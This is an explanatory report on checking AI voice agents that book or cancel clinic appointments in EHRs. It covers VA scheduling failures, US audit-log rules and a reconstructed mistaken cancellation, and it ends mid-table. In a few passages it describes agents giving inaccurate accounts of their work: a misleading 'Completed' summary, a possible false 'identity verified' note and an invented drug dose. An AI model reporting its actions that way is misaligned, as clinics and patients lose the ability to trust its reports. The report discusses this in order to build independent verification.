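Version checks give better protection when the software is changing an existing visit. In *HTTP, Idempotency, and FHIR*, Davis and Schneider (2017) discussed how to stop repeated updates from creating duplicate versions, and Schneider suggested the version check. If an Oracle reschedule times out and the software resends it with the old version number, Oracle will refuse the second command with a 409 if the first one worked. The 409 could also mean that a receptionist changed the visit in the meantime, so the software has to read the record to find out which happened.

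Some errors produce a valid booking. A misheard name or email address can lead the agent to the wrong patient. OneCloud's *Rescheduling and Cancelation of Appointments*, a guide to building voice agents, warns that confusing "Ben" with "Ken" can cancel somebody else's visit. It advises transferring the call when the agent can't find a match. Varma's guide instead has the software create a new patient record. If the software misheard an existing patient's surname and so found no match, that patient may end up with two records and an appointment in the new one.

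Visit types carry a similar risk. Varma recommends choosing the most general visit type when the patient's description matches none of the options. This avoids turning patients away, but a general visit may be too short or with the wrong clinician. Asking another question and then transferring the call would be safer.

A check that compares appointment times without their time zones can miss a wrong booking. Varma warns that Epic reads times in its own configured time zone. Suppose a health system's Epic runs on New York time, and a patient wants 2:30 p.m. at its Chicago clinic. If the software sends "14:30" and that slot is open, Epic books 2:30 p.m. New York time, which is 1:30 p.m. in Chicago. A program that compares the "14:30" requested with the "14:30" booked finds no error, so both times need to include the time zone.

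The last kind of failure is a success message from the integration software that doesn't match the EHR. Cisco's rescheduling template gives the agent a status code (fixed at 1000), the new appointment's identifier and a value showing whether the software booked a visit. It doesn't include the date, time or clinician, so the agent has to get those from the conversation or its own earlier command.

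The template has a step for verifying the new appointment, but this step checks the identifier in Epic's earlier reply and doesn't query the schedule again. Cisco also supplies Webex Connect's *Get Future Appointments Flow Template*, which retrieves a patient's upcoming visits from Epic. A clinic could run it after the last write and compare the results with the patient's request.

Integration software can also report a false failure. If Cisco's template books the new appointment on Thursday but can't cancel the old one on Tuesday, the whole process ends in failure. If the agent then tells the patient "I couldn't move your appointment," she won't know about the Thursday visit.

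### A read-back procedure

These steps are for an ordinary program to run, not the agent. The waiting times are suggestions, and each clinic should adjust them after timing its own system.

1. **Save the starting point.** Before the write, the program stores the details the patient has confirmed and a list of all her upcoming appointments, with their identifiers, times, statuses and any version numbers.

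2. **Send the write once.** The program stores the reply, including any record address, version and request number. Meanwhile the agent can say, "I'm sending that now. Please stay on the line while I check the schedule." It must not say that the visit is booked, moved or canceled.

3. **Query the schedule.** The program does this when the reply arrives, or after ten seconds without one. It reads the new record directly if it has the address, and also searches for all of the patient's upcoming appointments. Oracle's *Get a list of appointments* allows a search by patient, and AWS's list for Epic includes similar searches. The program shouldn't limit the search to booked visits, because that would hide a visit the EHR had saved as pending.

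4. **Compare the fields.** The table after these steps lists them. All of them have to match.

5. **Wait briefly if the new visit is missing.** The program queries again after two seconds and once more after another five. If the clinic's systems exchange appointments through messages that take minutes, the patient shouldn't have to wait on the phone. The agent can say, "I've sent the request, but it isn't confirmed yet. We'll text you when it is." If the old visit is still on the schedule, the agent should tell her that too.

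6. **Resend only after checking.** If the first write timed out and the visit is still missing after these queries, the program may send it one more time and then return to step 3. It should check again a few minutes after the call, in case the first command was only delayed. If the second attempt also times out, the call goes to staff.

7. **Finish a half-completed move.** If the new visit is correct but the old one is still booked, the program sends the cancellation once, provided the hospital allows it, and returns to step 3.

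8. **Release the confirmation.** The program builds it from the saved record: "You're booked with Dr. Lee at the Main Street clinic on Thursday, December 10, at 2:30 p.m. Your Tuesday visit is canceled."

9. **Hand everything else to staff.** This includes a wrong field, an unexpected status, a duplicate, or an old visit that the program can't cancel. The most urgent case is a patient whose old visit is gone and who has no new one. Staff should take that call immediately if the clinic is open, because other patients may be booking the remaining slots. They need the patient's request, the EHR's replies and the latest query results.

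| Field | What should match | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The record number, name and date of birth of the patient the caller identified | A booking for the caller instead of her parent |
| Status | "Booked," or the EHR's equivalent | A hold or a request that looks like a visit |
| Start and end | The agreed time, including the time zone, and the expected length | A visit an hour early, or one that is too short |
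| Clinician and location | The people and place the patient accepted | The right time at the wrong clinic |
| Visit type | The type that fits the patient's need, and whether it is in person or by video | A general visit in place of a specialist one |
| Special requests | Any note, interpreter or equipment in the request | A field that the EHR ignored |
| Old visit | Canceled, or the same record with the new time | A half-finished move |
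| Other visits | The same as in step 1 | A duplicate, or a cancellation of the wrong visit |

The software shouldn't assume that a moved visit keeps its identifier. Oracle's command changes the existing record, but *Scheduling*, by Redox, a company that connects health software, says that a visit canceled and later rescheduled gets a new identifier. Looking up only the old identifier would miss the new appointment.

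The program should also check whether a change is allowed before sending it. Varma describes an Epic setting that shows whether a patient may cancel a particular visit directly. Cerner, now Oracle Health, documents separate flags for whether software can cancel or reschedule an appointment. If the change isn't allowed, the agent should transfer the call without changing the old visit.

### What a read-back can't show

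A read-back can't catch a misheard detail that the patient confirmed by mistake. It also can't show whether the caller had the right to change the visit. If the clinic has two records for the same patient, a search of one won't find an old visit in the other.

The result may also be out of date, because some integration software keeps its own copy of the schedule to answer searches faster. A query to that copy may return an old appointment, or a new one that the EHR later rejected. The operator needs to make sure the read-back queries the EHR itself.

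Even a correct answer describes the booking at only one moment. A clinician may cancel Thursday's session an hour later, and an EHR can fail to track follow-up after a correct write, as happened at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Comparing the agent's reports with the schedule each day can find some of these later changes. A read-back also may not show who made a change, so the operator needs the audit trail to find out.

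Finally, the appointment record may not cover reminders, interpreters or equipment. Unless the program can query the systems that handle them, a staff member has to check them.

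## Lost follow-up at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

A clinic can save an appointment change correctly and still lose track of the patient, because some changes are supposed to start further work. When a patient misses a visit, for example, somebody has to call to arrange another. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs about 170 medical centers for military veterans, expected its new EHR to prompt those calls, but it sometimes didn't. Staff, not an AI agent, made the appointment changes, and they saved them correctly.

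VA ordered the electronic health record (EHR) system in 2018 from Cerner, which Oracle bought in June 2022. VA's independent Office of Inspector General (OIG) has since described three separate faults that kept patients off the lists staff use to schedule care.

### A missed visit in Columbus

VA OIG's *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024) is about a patient in Columbus, Ohio, with a history of depression, suicide attempts and substance use. The patient returned to VA for mental health care in spring 2022 after a gap of more than 10 months, and the OIG counts the days from that return.

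| Day | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The patient has a phone visit with primary care and asks about restarting medication |
| 3 | The patient sees a psychologist, who plans another visit in two weeks |
| 14 | The patient misses that visit. The psychologist and a scheduler each leave a voicemail. The scheduler also mails a letter and marks the visit "no show" |
| 45 | A scheduler calls and writes again, after the patient also missed a primary care visit on day 16 |
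| 56 | The patient dies of an accidental overdose |
| 64 | An administrator reports to Oracle that missed and canceled visits aren't reaching the rescheduling queue |
| 121 | Columbus receives a list of affected patients and starts to review their care |
| 135 | Oracle records the problem as resolved |
| 136 | Columbus records the death, which a funeral home had reported |
| 158 | Columbus leaders tell the family about the scheduling error |

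When the visit was marked "no show," the EHR changed the appointment's status. It should also have put the patient in a request queue, a list of people for schedulers to call, but it did not.

The queue mattered because VA required more calls on later days. After a missed mental health visit, staff had to send a letter and phone the patient on three separate days. On day 14 they sent the letter and made two calls, which left at least two more days of calling. Nothing prompted them to make the remaining calls. The schedule showed the correct status, and the patient was missing from the queue, just as a patient who needed no call would be.

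The OIG doesn't say exactly why the request never reached the queue, but the reply from VA's deputy secretary suggests a possible cause. The EHR creates these requests through a "processing option" that VA sets for each type of appointment. If that option were missing for one type, the EHR would never create a request for a missed visit of that type, even if staff marked the visit correctly.

### How far the error explains the death

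The OIG confirmed that the error led staff to miss the required calls. It concluded only that the lack of contact "may have contributed" to the patient's disengagement from treatment, relapse and death.

The caution is reasonable because the OIG found other failures. The nurse practitioner who handled the first visit didn't take a full mental health history. The psychologist didn't thoroughly evaluate the patient's severe depression, and the psychologist's supervisor didn't notice. VA also didn't send the supportive letters the patient should have received after it removed a suicide-risk flag in 2021. The OIG says this may have contributed to the patient's earlier lack of engagement.

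Nobody can know whether more calls would have helped. In 2020 the patient missed four video appointments in a row, and staff couldn't get through to reschedule. But in 2022 the patient had asked for care and kept the first appointment with the psychologist, so another call might have helped.

VA staff later reviewed 21,658 appointments, starting with those in mental health. This figure is not a count of patients harmed by the fault.

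### Orders in the "unknown queue"

The second fault appeared in Spokane, Washington, where VA began using the full EHR in October 2020. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) describes the fault. To order a follow-up visit or a test, a clinician chose a location from a menu, which included locations that Cerner's software hadn't matched to that kind of order. If the clinician picked one of these, the EHR accepted the order as successful but sent it to a holding list called the unknown queue, without warning the clinician. The department that was supposed to provide the care never received the order.

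Spokane's staff couldn't open the queue themselves, and VA leaders told the OIG that Cerner hadn't mentioned it before the launch. The staff learned that orders were missing when patients asked about X-rays and scans that nobody had scheduled. A radiology technician reported the problem four days after the launch, and Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders the next day.

By June 2021, the EHR had sent more than 11,000 orders to the queue. Of these, 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 for other services, including follow-up appointments. VA's clinicians reviewed 1,286 orders and found 149 cases of harm:

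- 2 were major, meaning lasting damage or a need for surgery or inpatient care;
- 52 were moderate, meaning a longer hospital stay or a higher level of care;
- 95 were minor, with no injury and no extra care.

That is about 12% of the orders they reviewed, but the OIG doesn't say how VA chose them, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The OIG also relied on VA's data without verifying them.

In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a four-week follow-up for a homeless veteran at risk of suicide. The order went to the unknown queue, and nobody booked the visit. Six weeks after the first appointment, the veteran called a crisis line with suicidal thoughts and went into a psychiatric hospital. In a minor case, a patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment.

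Donald Remy, VA's deputy secretary at the time, disputed parts of the report. He argued that the queue was a deliberate safety net for orders the EHR couldn't deliver, that most such orders resulted from human error, and that the radiology orders shouldn't count because they came from walk-in patients. The OIG replied that staff had to deal with every one of those orders. Even by Remy's count, 2,512 orders went unfilled, which he called a shared failure by VA and Cerner to monitor the queue.

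Remy was right that it is better to hold an undeliverable order than to lose it, and VA leaders in the region later wanted to keep the queue. But VA's old EHR handled such orders more safely, because it warned the clinician and did not accept the order until it was valid.

Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning in February 2022. From March 2022, VA could list the queue's contents itself. Some orders still went to the queue after these changes. On June 23, 2022, a VA official told the OIG that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the OIG had found 522 that morning. Remy later wrote that 28 was the average for Spokane alone, while the OIG had counted orders from six medical centers. Both figures could therefore be right, and anyone watching only Spokane's queue would have missed most of the backlog.

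### Appointments that dropped off the schedule

VA OIG's *Scheduling Challenges Within the New Electronic Health Record May Affect Future Sites* (2024) describes a third fault. When a clinician takes leave, a scheduler blocks those dates. The EHR then removes the existing appointments from the clinician's schedule and puts them in a "displaced appointment" queue for staff to rebook. Some appointments never reached that queue, and others disappeared from it.

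Staff at four of the five medical centers then using the EHR filed 28 reports of this between July 2021 and August 2023. According to one report, an earlier failure had lost almost 200 appointments for a single clinician. Some veterans arrived for visits that schedulers hadn't known they needed to rebook. Nobody knows how many patients this affected, because VA had no data on appointments that should have reached the queue but didn't.

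Some schedulers began taking screenshots of the affected appointments in case they disappeared from the queue. This crude check works because the screenshots provide a list that doesn't depend on the queue.

### What VA had fixed by 2026

VA appears to have dealt with the known causes of the first two faults. Nextgov's *Issues with VA’s new EHR have contributed to patient harms* (2024) says VA had addressed the unknown queue. VA OIG's web page for *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* lists one recommendation, to evaluate the queue, as implemented in February 2023, and the other, to review why Cerner hadn't told VA about the queue, as not implemented.

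The page for VA OIG's *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* lists all five recommendations from the Columbus case as implemented. In April 2025, the OIG closed the one on monitoring the EHR's scheduling functions. The last, on how often staff must try to reach patients who miss mental health visits, stayed open until May 2026.

A closed recommendation means the OIG accepted VA's actions. It doesn't show how many patients still drop out of the queues, and neither VA nor the OIG seems to have published a count.

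The evidence on displaced appointments is weaker. VA planned software updates for February and April 2024, but the OIG finished its work before the February update, so it didn't check whether they helped.

Other scheduling problems have appeared since. The Spokesman-Review reported in December 2025 that VA had warned staff on August 29 that the EHR was failing to record information about upcoming appointments. The problem had already lasted two days. Reading the record back could catch this kind of failure, because the information is missing from the record.

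VA restarted the rollout in April 2026 at four sites in Michigan, saying it had fixed "hundreds of problems," according to MDedge's *VA Restarts EHR Rollout After Addressing Issues*. The association of VA physicians and dentists has asked for a pause until independent safety reviews are complete (Graham, 2026, *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause*). VA instead plans to double the rollout in 2027 (Oliverio, 2026, *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B*).

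### Why no error appeared

Software normally reports an error when it tries to do something and fails. In Columbus, the EHR changed the status successfully. If the setting that creates a rescheduling request was missing, the EHR never tried to create one, so there was no failure to report. In Spokane, the EHR treated delivery of an order to the unknown queue as a success.

A read-back of the appointment, like the one for Epic and Oracle bookings, would have missed the Columbus fault because the saved status, "no show," was what the scheduler had requested. In Spokane there was often no appointment to query, and a query for the order would have returned it just as the clinician had signed it. A displaced appointment may have passed its read-back on the day of booking and disappeared months later.

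To find these patients, a program has to start from the schedule and the orders, because a queue can't show who is missing from it. The program lists everyone who needs follow-up and removes those whose follow-up is under way or finished:

lost = needs follow-up \ (open request ∪ new appointment ∪ closed with a reason)

The symbol ∪ combines the lists. "Closed with a reason" covers patients who declined another visit or whom staff couldn't reach after all the required attempts. Any patient left over needs a person's attention.

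If Columbus had run this comparison each morning, it would have found the patient on day 15, 41 days before the patient died and 49 days before the administrator's report.

| Fault | What staff saw | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The missed visit created no request | A visit correctly marked "no show" | Compare each day's missed and canceled visits with open requests and new bookings |
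| The order went to the unknown queue | An order the EHR had accepted | List orders that still have no appointment after a few days, and count the orders in every holding queue |
| The displaced visit vanished | Blocked dates on the clinician's schedule | Save the list of visits before blocking the dates, then find each one in the queue or at a new time |

A request can also reach the right queue and go unhandled. Every queue therefore needs a named person to work through it, a backup, and an alert when the oldest item passes a time limit. Working through a queue takes staff time. A leader in Spokane estimated that staff spent 165 hours on the unknown queue between November 2021 and early May 2022, or about six hours a week.

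A clinic can test for the first two faults before it starts using an EHR or an agent. In a test copy, staff can mark one visit of each type as missed and another as canceled, then check whether both requests arrive. They can also send a test order to every location on the menu. They should repeat these tests whenever the clinic adds a visit type or location. The displaced-appointment fault was intermittent, so a single test could miss it, and only a regular comparison would catch it reliably.

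### When an agent marks a visit as missed or canceled

Staff and patients partly made up for the faults at VA. In Columbus, the psychologist noticed the empty appointment, called the patient and asked a scheduler to call too. In Spokane, patients asked about their missing scans. If an agent updates the day's missed visits overnight, perhaps nobody will notice that a particular patient didn't come. That makes the daily comparison more important, and its results belong on the clinic's exception list.

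Suppose a patient calls to cancel and the agent says, "Your visit is canceled. Someone will call you to find a new time." Reading back the appointment record can confirm only the cancellation. Before the agent promises a call, ordinary software should check that the queue contains a request with the patient's name, the type of visit, a due date and a person responsible. The agent could more safely offer a new time during the call, so that the patient doesn't depend on the queue.

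The operator should run the tests through the agent's service account. An EHR may apply different rules to cancellations sent through an interface than to those a scheduler enters on screen, so a test by staff might not show what happens when the agent cancels.

At VA, schedulers and clinicians used different parts of the EHR, and VA OIG found that clinicians couldn't see schedulers' notes, including why a patient had canceled. If a patient tells an agent she is canceling because she feels too ill to travel, a note in the scheduling software might never reach her doctor, so the agent should also send her message to clinical staff.

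Some changes that sound simple require canceling the appointment. For example, VA's schedulers had to cancel an office visit and create a new appointment to turn it into a video visit. If an agent did the same, the cancellation could put the patient in the rescheduling queue despite her new appointment. A scheduler might then call her unnecessarily or book a duplicate. The software should close the rescheduling request once it has confirmed the new appointment.

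Agents may also make the rebooking calls. In May 2022, VA cut the required number of attempts to reach a patient from four to two at sites with the new electronic health record (EHR), partly because the software didn't readily track attempts for each appointment. VA OIG objected that patients' standard of care then depended on which EHR their clinic used. An agent could easily make all the calls, but the clinic should take the number of calls, and the date and outcome of each, from the phone system's log rather than from the agent's own report.

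## What US audit rules record about an AI agent's changes

A phone system's log can show how many calls an agent made, but settling a dispute about an appointment usually takes more than one log. Suppose a patient arrives on Thursday, December 3, for a 9:15 visit with Dr. Lee, and the receptionist finds it canceled. The patient says she never asked for that. On Monday afternoon, the clinic's AI agent had taken a call about her appointments, and its summary reads "Patient requested cancellation. Completed."

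Several things could have happened, and each would leave its traces in a different place:

| What may have happened | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|
| A receptionist canceled the visit, or the patient did so online | The EHR's audit trail, which would list a different account |
| Somebody else phoned and gave the patient's details | The identity check, the caller's number and the voice on the recording |
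| Speech recognition got her request wrong | The recording, compared with the transcript |
| The agent canceled a visit nobody had mentioned | The recording, compared with the tool call |
| The integration software resent an old command | The software's log of what it sent and when |
| She asked for the cancellation and forgot | The recording |

US rules are fairly specific about the audit trail in the first row. They leave most of the other evidence to the operator.

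### The rules in force in December 2026

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US law on health information privacy, applies to clinics and to the vendors that handle patient data for them. Its one-sentence audit requirement, section 164.312(b) in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, calls for mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information.

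The sentence doesn't list what an entry must contain. Section 164.308 requires regular reviews of audit logs, but the rule sets no fixed interval, according to guidance on the security company Ordr's website. Each organization uses its own risk analysis to decide what to record and how often to review it. A clinic could therefore comply with a log showing that a service account canceled the visit, even if the log contained nothing about the phone call.

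Other parts of section 164.312 are relevant to an agent. A clinic must allow access only to people and "software programs" with access rights, so the rule, which dates from 2003, already covers software users. The clinic must also give every user a unique name or number, protect records from improper alteration, and verify that anyone seeking access is who they claim to be.

The Security Rule may become stricter. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a rewrite in January 2025 but has taken the final rule off its current agenda. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) reports a delay until July 2027 or later. HHS finished a different HIPAA rule in November, which gives organizations 15 days to answer patients' requests for their records, according to Pennic's *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026). That could affect how soon the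 patient sees her file, but it doesn't change what the clinic has to log.

The federal certification program for EHRs goes into more detail. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), part of HHS, runs it. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) calls the program voluntary, though Medicare's payment rules push most hospitals toward certified software. Several of the program's criteria concern audit logs, and two matter most for this dispute.

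The first, 45 CFR 170.315(d)(2), requires that the EHR:

- record actions on electronic health information, and do so by default;
- let only a limited set of users turn the log off, if anyone can, and record whether it is on;
- prevent its own functions from changing, overwriting or deleting entries;
- be able to detect whether someone has altered the log.

The second, 170.315(d)(3), requires that users be able to create a report for a chosen period and sort its entries. Both criteria rely on ASTM E2147, a technical standard for health care audit logs, for the contents of an entry. The required information includes the date and time, the patient, the user, the type of action and the data involved.

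HHS nearly removed these two criteria this year. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed both for removal, and Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* shows them among 13 privacy and security criteria that ONC planned to drop. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investors' newsletter, reports that HHS abandoned that part of the plan after most commenters opposed it. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) also reports that the final rule preserves the privacy and security requirements. The final rule removes 14 of the program's 60 criteria and revises seven. Most of it takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a review for Congress. The audit criteria therefore apply now and should still apply after that date.

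In Gayed's account of the comments, health-care providers feared that they would have to verify the security features themselves and that developers would drop some to save money. Small and rural providers were the most worried, because they have the least power to get such features into a contract. A clinic already has to negotiate these features with its phone agent's vendor and verify them itself, because the criteria cover EHRs and similar health software but not the agent or its call logs. The criteria also don't specifically address appointment scheduling, so the operator should ask whether the EHR's certified audit log includes the scheduling module.

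### What an EHR audit entry leaves out

For the disputed visit, the EHR's entry might read: November 30, 4:10:35 p.m.; user SVC-VOICE-01; patient 77120; appointment 5512; status changed from "booked" to "canceled."

The audit record is strong evidence about the change itself. It shows that the cancellation was made through the agent's login on Monday afternoon, which rules out a receptionist working under her own account. It also gives the appointment number, which the clinic can search for in the agent's logs.

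The entry doesn't show that the agent decided to cancel, because any person or program with the service account's password could have made the change. If the reminder system uses the same login, or an administrator tests commands with it, their changes look exactly like the agent's. The clinic can prevent this by giving each product its own account and forbidding staff to use it. That is also the safest way to meet HIPAA's requirement for unique user identities.

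An EHR entry usually doesn't include what the patient said. Some EHRs have a field for the cancellation reason, but the software may fill it with a standard code such as "patient request" every time. In this case, that code would be the same claim the patient disputes.

The model's version is normally missing too, although the vendor may change the model or its instructions several times a year. Without the version, the clinic can't tell whether Monday's agent is the one it tested, or find other calls that the same fault may have affected. Certification never filled this gap. Until now it has required EHRs to show clinicians "model cards" about the training and validation of tools that make clinical predictions, but these cards describe a tool in general and wouldn't have identified the version that answered a particular phone call. Pennic reports that the new rule removes this requirement.

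### Naming both the agent and the caller

FHIR has two kinds of record that can hold more of this information. An AuditEvent describes something that happened in a system, for security purposes. The system that receives a command usually creates the AuditEvent. A Provenance record describes where a piece of data came from, and the software that made the change usually supplies this record.

An AuditEvent can list several participants in one event and mark which of them initiated it. For the cancellation, it could list the agent as a device and the patient as a person, along with the appointment, the time and the outcome. A Provenance record makes the relationship between them explicit. Its main fields could contain:

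| Field | Meaning | Value for the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| target | The record that changed, preferably the exact version | Appointment 5512, version 4 |
| recorded | When the software wrote this entry | November 30, 4:10:35 p.m. |
| activity | What happened | Cancellation |
| agent.who | Who or what acted | A device entry for the scheduling agent, with its software version |
| agent.onBehalfOf | For whom it acted | The patient |
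| entity | What the change was based on | A reference to the call recording |

If a mother phones about her son's visit, "onBehalfOf" can point to her instead of him. This is better than recording only a service account, because a reviewer can see who the caller claimed to be.

But the field shows only what the software entered, which may be wrong. The Provenance record would still list the patient if a stranger passed the identity check, or if the agent canceled a visit that she never mentioned. The software should fill in the field from the result of the identity check, and the language model shouldn't be able to edit it.

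FHIR defines these records but doesn't require anyone to use them for appointments, and the certification criteria don't require an EHR to share its audit log as AuditEvents. The operator therefore has to ask whether its EHR accepts a Provenance record with an appointment change. If it doesn't, the integration software can keep the same fields in its own log. This will matter more as other software becomes able to change records, and ONC wants its future rules for FHIR interfaces to "move beyond read-only interactions."

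### One cancellation, reconstructed

To find out what happened on Monday, the clinic needs entries from several systems and a way to link them. The integration software should give each requested change an identifier and attach it to everything connected with that change. The table shows the complete trail for change C-48213. The patient had two 9:15 visits with Dr. Lee, on Thursday, December 3, and Thursday, December 10.

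| Time (p.m.) | Entry | System that wrote it | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:08:12 | Call | Phone system | Incoming call from a number ending in 0142, which isn't in the patient's record |
| 4:08:50 | Identity check | Integration software | Name and date of birth match patient 77120 |
| 4:10:21 | Recording | Phone system | The caller asks to cancel "the Thursday one, next week" |
| 4:10:21 | Transcript | Speech recognition | "the Thursday one" |
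| 4:10:29 | Confirmed request | Integration software | The caller says yes to canceling "your Thursday visit with Dr. Lee"; the software stores this as appointment 5512, December 3 |
| 4:10:34 | Tool call | Integration software | CancelAppointment for 5512, with the versions of the model and its instructions |
| 4:10:35 | Raw reply | Integration software | Code 200, with no error in the body |
| 4:10:35 | Audit entry | EHR | SVC-VOICE-01 changes 5512 from "booked" to "canceled" |
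| 4:10:36 | End of call | Phone system | The caller hangs up |
| 4:10:37 | Read-back | Integration software | 5512 is canceled, and the December 10 visit is still booked |
| 4:10:41 | Notice | Text-message service | A text with the full date goes to a number ending in 0177; the phone company reports that it can't deliver it |

The patient was right that she had asked to cancel the December 10 visit. Speech recognition dropped the words "next week," so the agent took "Thursday" to mean the nearest one. Its question to her didn't include a date, so her "yes" could have meant either visit.

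Nearly every other entry supports the clinic's mistaken version. The transcript contains a request to cancel a Thursday visit, the tool call matches the stored request, the EHR accepted the command, and the read-back matched the expected result. Only the recording contains the missing words, so if the clinic had kept just the transcript, it would probably have told the patient she was wrong.

The trail also shows why nobody caught the error on Monday. The caller hung up a second before the software could release a confirmation with the date, and the text went to an old number. The agent should say the full date before it cancels anything, and undelivered notices should go to staff. The clinic also has to ask the patient about December 10, since that visit is still on the schedule.

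The identity check doesn't prove that the patient called, because a relative or an ex-partner might also know her name and date of birth. The unfamiliar phone number would have been a reason for suspicion. The patient can settle the question by listening to the recording and saying whether the voice is hers.

Joining the entries is harder if the EHR's audit log has no field for the clinic's identifier, because the clinic then has to match on the appointment number, the service account and the time. If the EHR returns its own request number, as Oracle's does, the software should store that too. A call that makes two changes needs one identifier for the call and a separate one for each change.

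Matching by time works only if the clocks agree. If the vendor's clock runs three minutes fast, the cancellation in the EHR will appear to come before the patient's call. The certification criteria on audit logs require synchronized clocks, and ONC's *Overview and Key Dates* (2024) explains that developers may now use any version of the Network Time Protocol, the usual method of setting computers' clocks. The certification program doesn't require the agent's vendor to synchronize its clock, so the clinic should require it in the contract.

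### Why the agent's summary isn't a log

The agent's summary, "Patient requested cancellation. Completed," is accurate word for word but would have misled the clinic. The model wrote it from the faulty transcript, so it repeats the transcript's error and omits the useful details.

The software that performs a step logs it at the time. The language model writes its summary afterward, and the summary can be false, like the drug dose that an agent invented in Guo and colleagues' tests. A scheduling agent could write "identity verified" after a call in which it never ran the check. The reviewer should look for the check's log entry and treat the check as failed if there isn't one.

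The same caution applies to asking the agent why it canceled the visit, because it would compose a plausible answer after the event. The recording and the stored tool call are better evidence because they existed before anyone complained. A summary is still useful for finding a call among thousands, if staff label it as the model's work and store it apart from the logs.

### Who holds the log, and how to detect changes

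Many of the entries in the table start out on the vendor's computers. If the only copy stays there, the clinic has to ask the vendor for evidence about the vendor's own product. Even an honest vendor may delete its logs after 30 days, keep only summaries, or go out of business. HIPAA also requires agreements under which the vendor returns or destroys patient data, where feasible, when the contract ends. A clinic that hasn't arranged for a copy could lose its evidence when the vendor complies.

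The vendor should therefore send each entry within minutes to storage that the clinic controls. Neither the vendor nor the agent's service account should be able to change or delete entries there. Some storage services offer a "write once" setting that blocks all changes, even by administrators, for a fixed period.

The clinic also needs a way to tell whether someone has edited the log. One common method is a hash chain, which uses the kind of short code that ThinkingBox computes to detect changes in a database. For the *i*th entry, *eᵢ*, the software computes:

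*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *eᵢ*)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the previous hash to the new entry, so each hash depends on every earlier entry. If someone changes appointment 5512 in Monday's tool call to another number, the hashes for that entry and every later one no longer match.

A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes after making the change. Someone could also delete the last few entries without changing the earlier ones. To catch either, the clinic can send the latest hash to a separate system every hour. An altered or shortened log would not match the saved hash.

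The chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them. If the transcript was wrong on Monday, the chain preserves the wrong transcript. It also can't reveal that the software failed to write an entry. To find missing entries, the clinic has to compare its logs with the schedule, which is part of a daily reconciliation.

### How long to keep recordings

HIPAA is unclear about how long clinics must keep audit logs, although people often say it requires six years. Section 164.316 sets a six-year period for policies and for records of any action, activity or assessment that the Security Rule requires an organization to document. It doesn't mention routine audit entries, and neither section 164.312(b) nor the certification criteria set a period for them. Many organizations keep them for six years to be safe. State laws on medical records may require a longer period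 for anything in the patient's record.

Keeping the written entries for six years is reasonable, since they are small and contain little beyond the appointment. Recordings reveal more about patients. Patients explain why they need a visit, and even when moving an appointment they can mention a pregnancy, a relapse or a violent partner. A recording also captures the patient's voice, which can identify them and which a thief could imitate. In some states, including California, the clinic generally needs every caller's consent to record.

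The audio also accumulates quickly. A clinic with 1,000 appointment changes a week, at six minutes a call, records 100 hours in that time. If it kept every recording for six years, it would have about 31,000 hours of patients talking about their health.

Deleting all recordings after a fixed 90 days would often destroy the evidence before anyone needs it. A patient whose visit is five months away may not learn of a wrong cancellation until she arrives. Counting from the date of the affected visit makes more sense. If the clinic deletes each recording 60 days after that date, and visits are eight weeks away on average, it will hold about 1,700 hours of recordings at a time. If there is a complaint about a call, the clinic should not delete that recording on schedule.

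Under this schedule, if a patient sues two years later over a missed cancer check, neither the patient nor the clinic will have the recording as evidence. For high-risk visits, the clinic could wait longer to delete the few seconds that contain the request and the confirmation. Either way, it should put the recording's hash in the chain instead of the audio. The hash can show that a surviving recording is unaltered, and the clinic can delete the audio on time without breaking the chain.

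Access matters as much as the deletion date. The clinic can let schedulers see the written trail but allow only a few people to play recordings, and it can log each playback. A patient who disputes a change should be able to hear her own call, even if the clinic doesn't consider it part of the records that HIPAA entitles her to see.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sets logging duties for AI systems themselves. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and users of those systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties don't apply yet, and an agent that only books, moves and cancels visits probably won't fall under them. It could if it also decided how urgently emergency patients need care, or judged for a public authority whether someone is eligible for health services. A European clinic would still have to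 follow the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, which limits how long it can keep a recording of the call.

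## Sierra's mammogram bookings and what counts as confirmation

Some vendors charge only when their agents achieve a result, so logs can be used to settle bills as well as disputes. Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, charges this way. In Las Vegas on November 17, 2026, its co-founder Clay Bavor said one of its agents had doubled mammogram scheduling in an outreach campaign. In his example, according to Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026), the agent contacted a patient overdue for screening, asked when she was free, checked three nearby clinics, and followed up with an appointment and reminders.

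Bavor didn't name the client or say how many patients went on to have the screening. He also gave no starting number, so bookings could have gone from 50 to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000. It is unclear what the agent replaced. If the client had only mailed letters before, phone calls from anyone might have doubled its bookings.

The results Sierra charges for include successful appointments, referrals, and resolved questions about claims or benefits. "If and only if that happens, is there a charge," Bavor said. So the bill depends on what the contract counts as a successful appointment.

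### From a list of patients to completed screenings

Health Data Management suggests that a provider track the original list of eligible patients, how many the agent reached, how many accepted a slot and how many completed the exam. Counting the bookings still on the schedule a day later is also useful because it excludes appointments that never existed, duplicates staff deleted, and visits the patient or clinic canceled almost immediately.

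The numbers below are invented. They compare 1,000 overdue patients whom staff call with 1,000 similar patients whom an agent calls.

| Stage | Staff | Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
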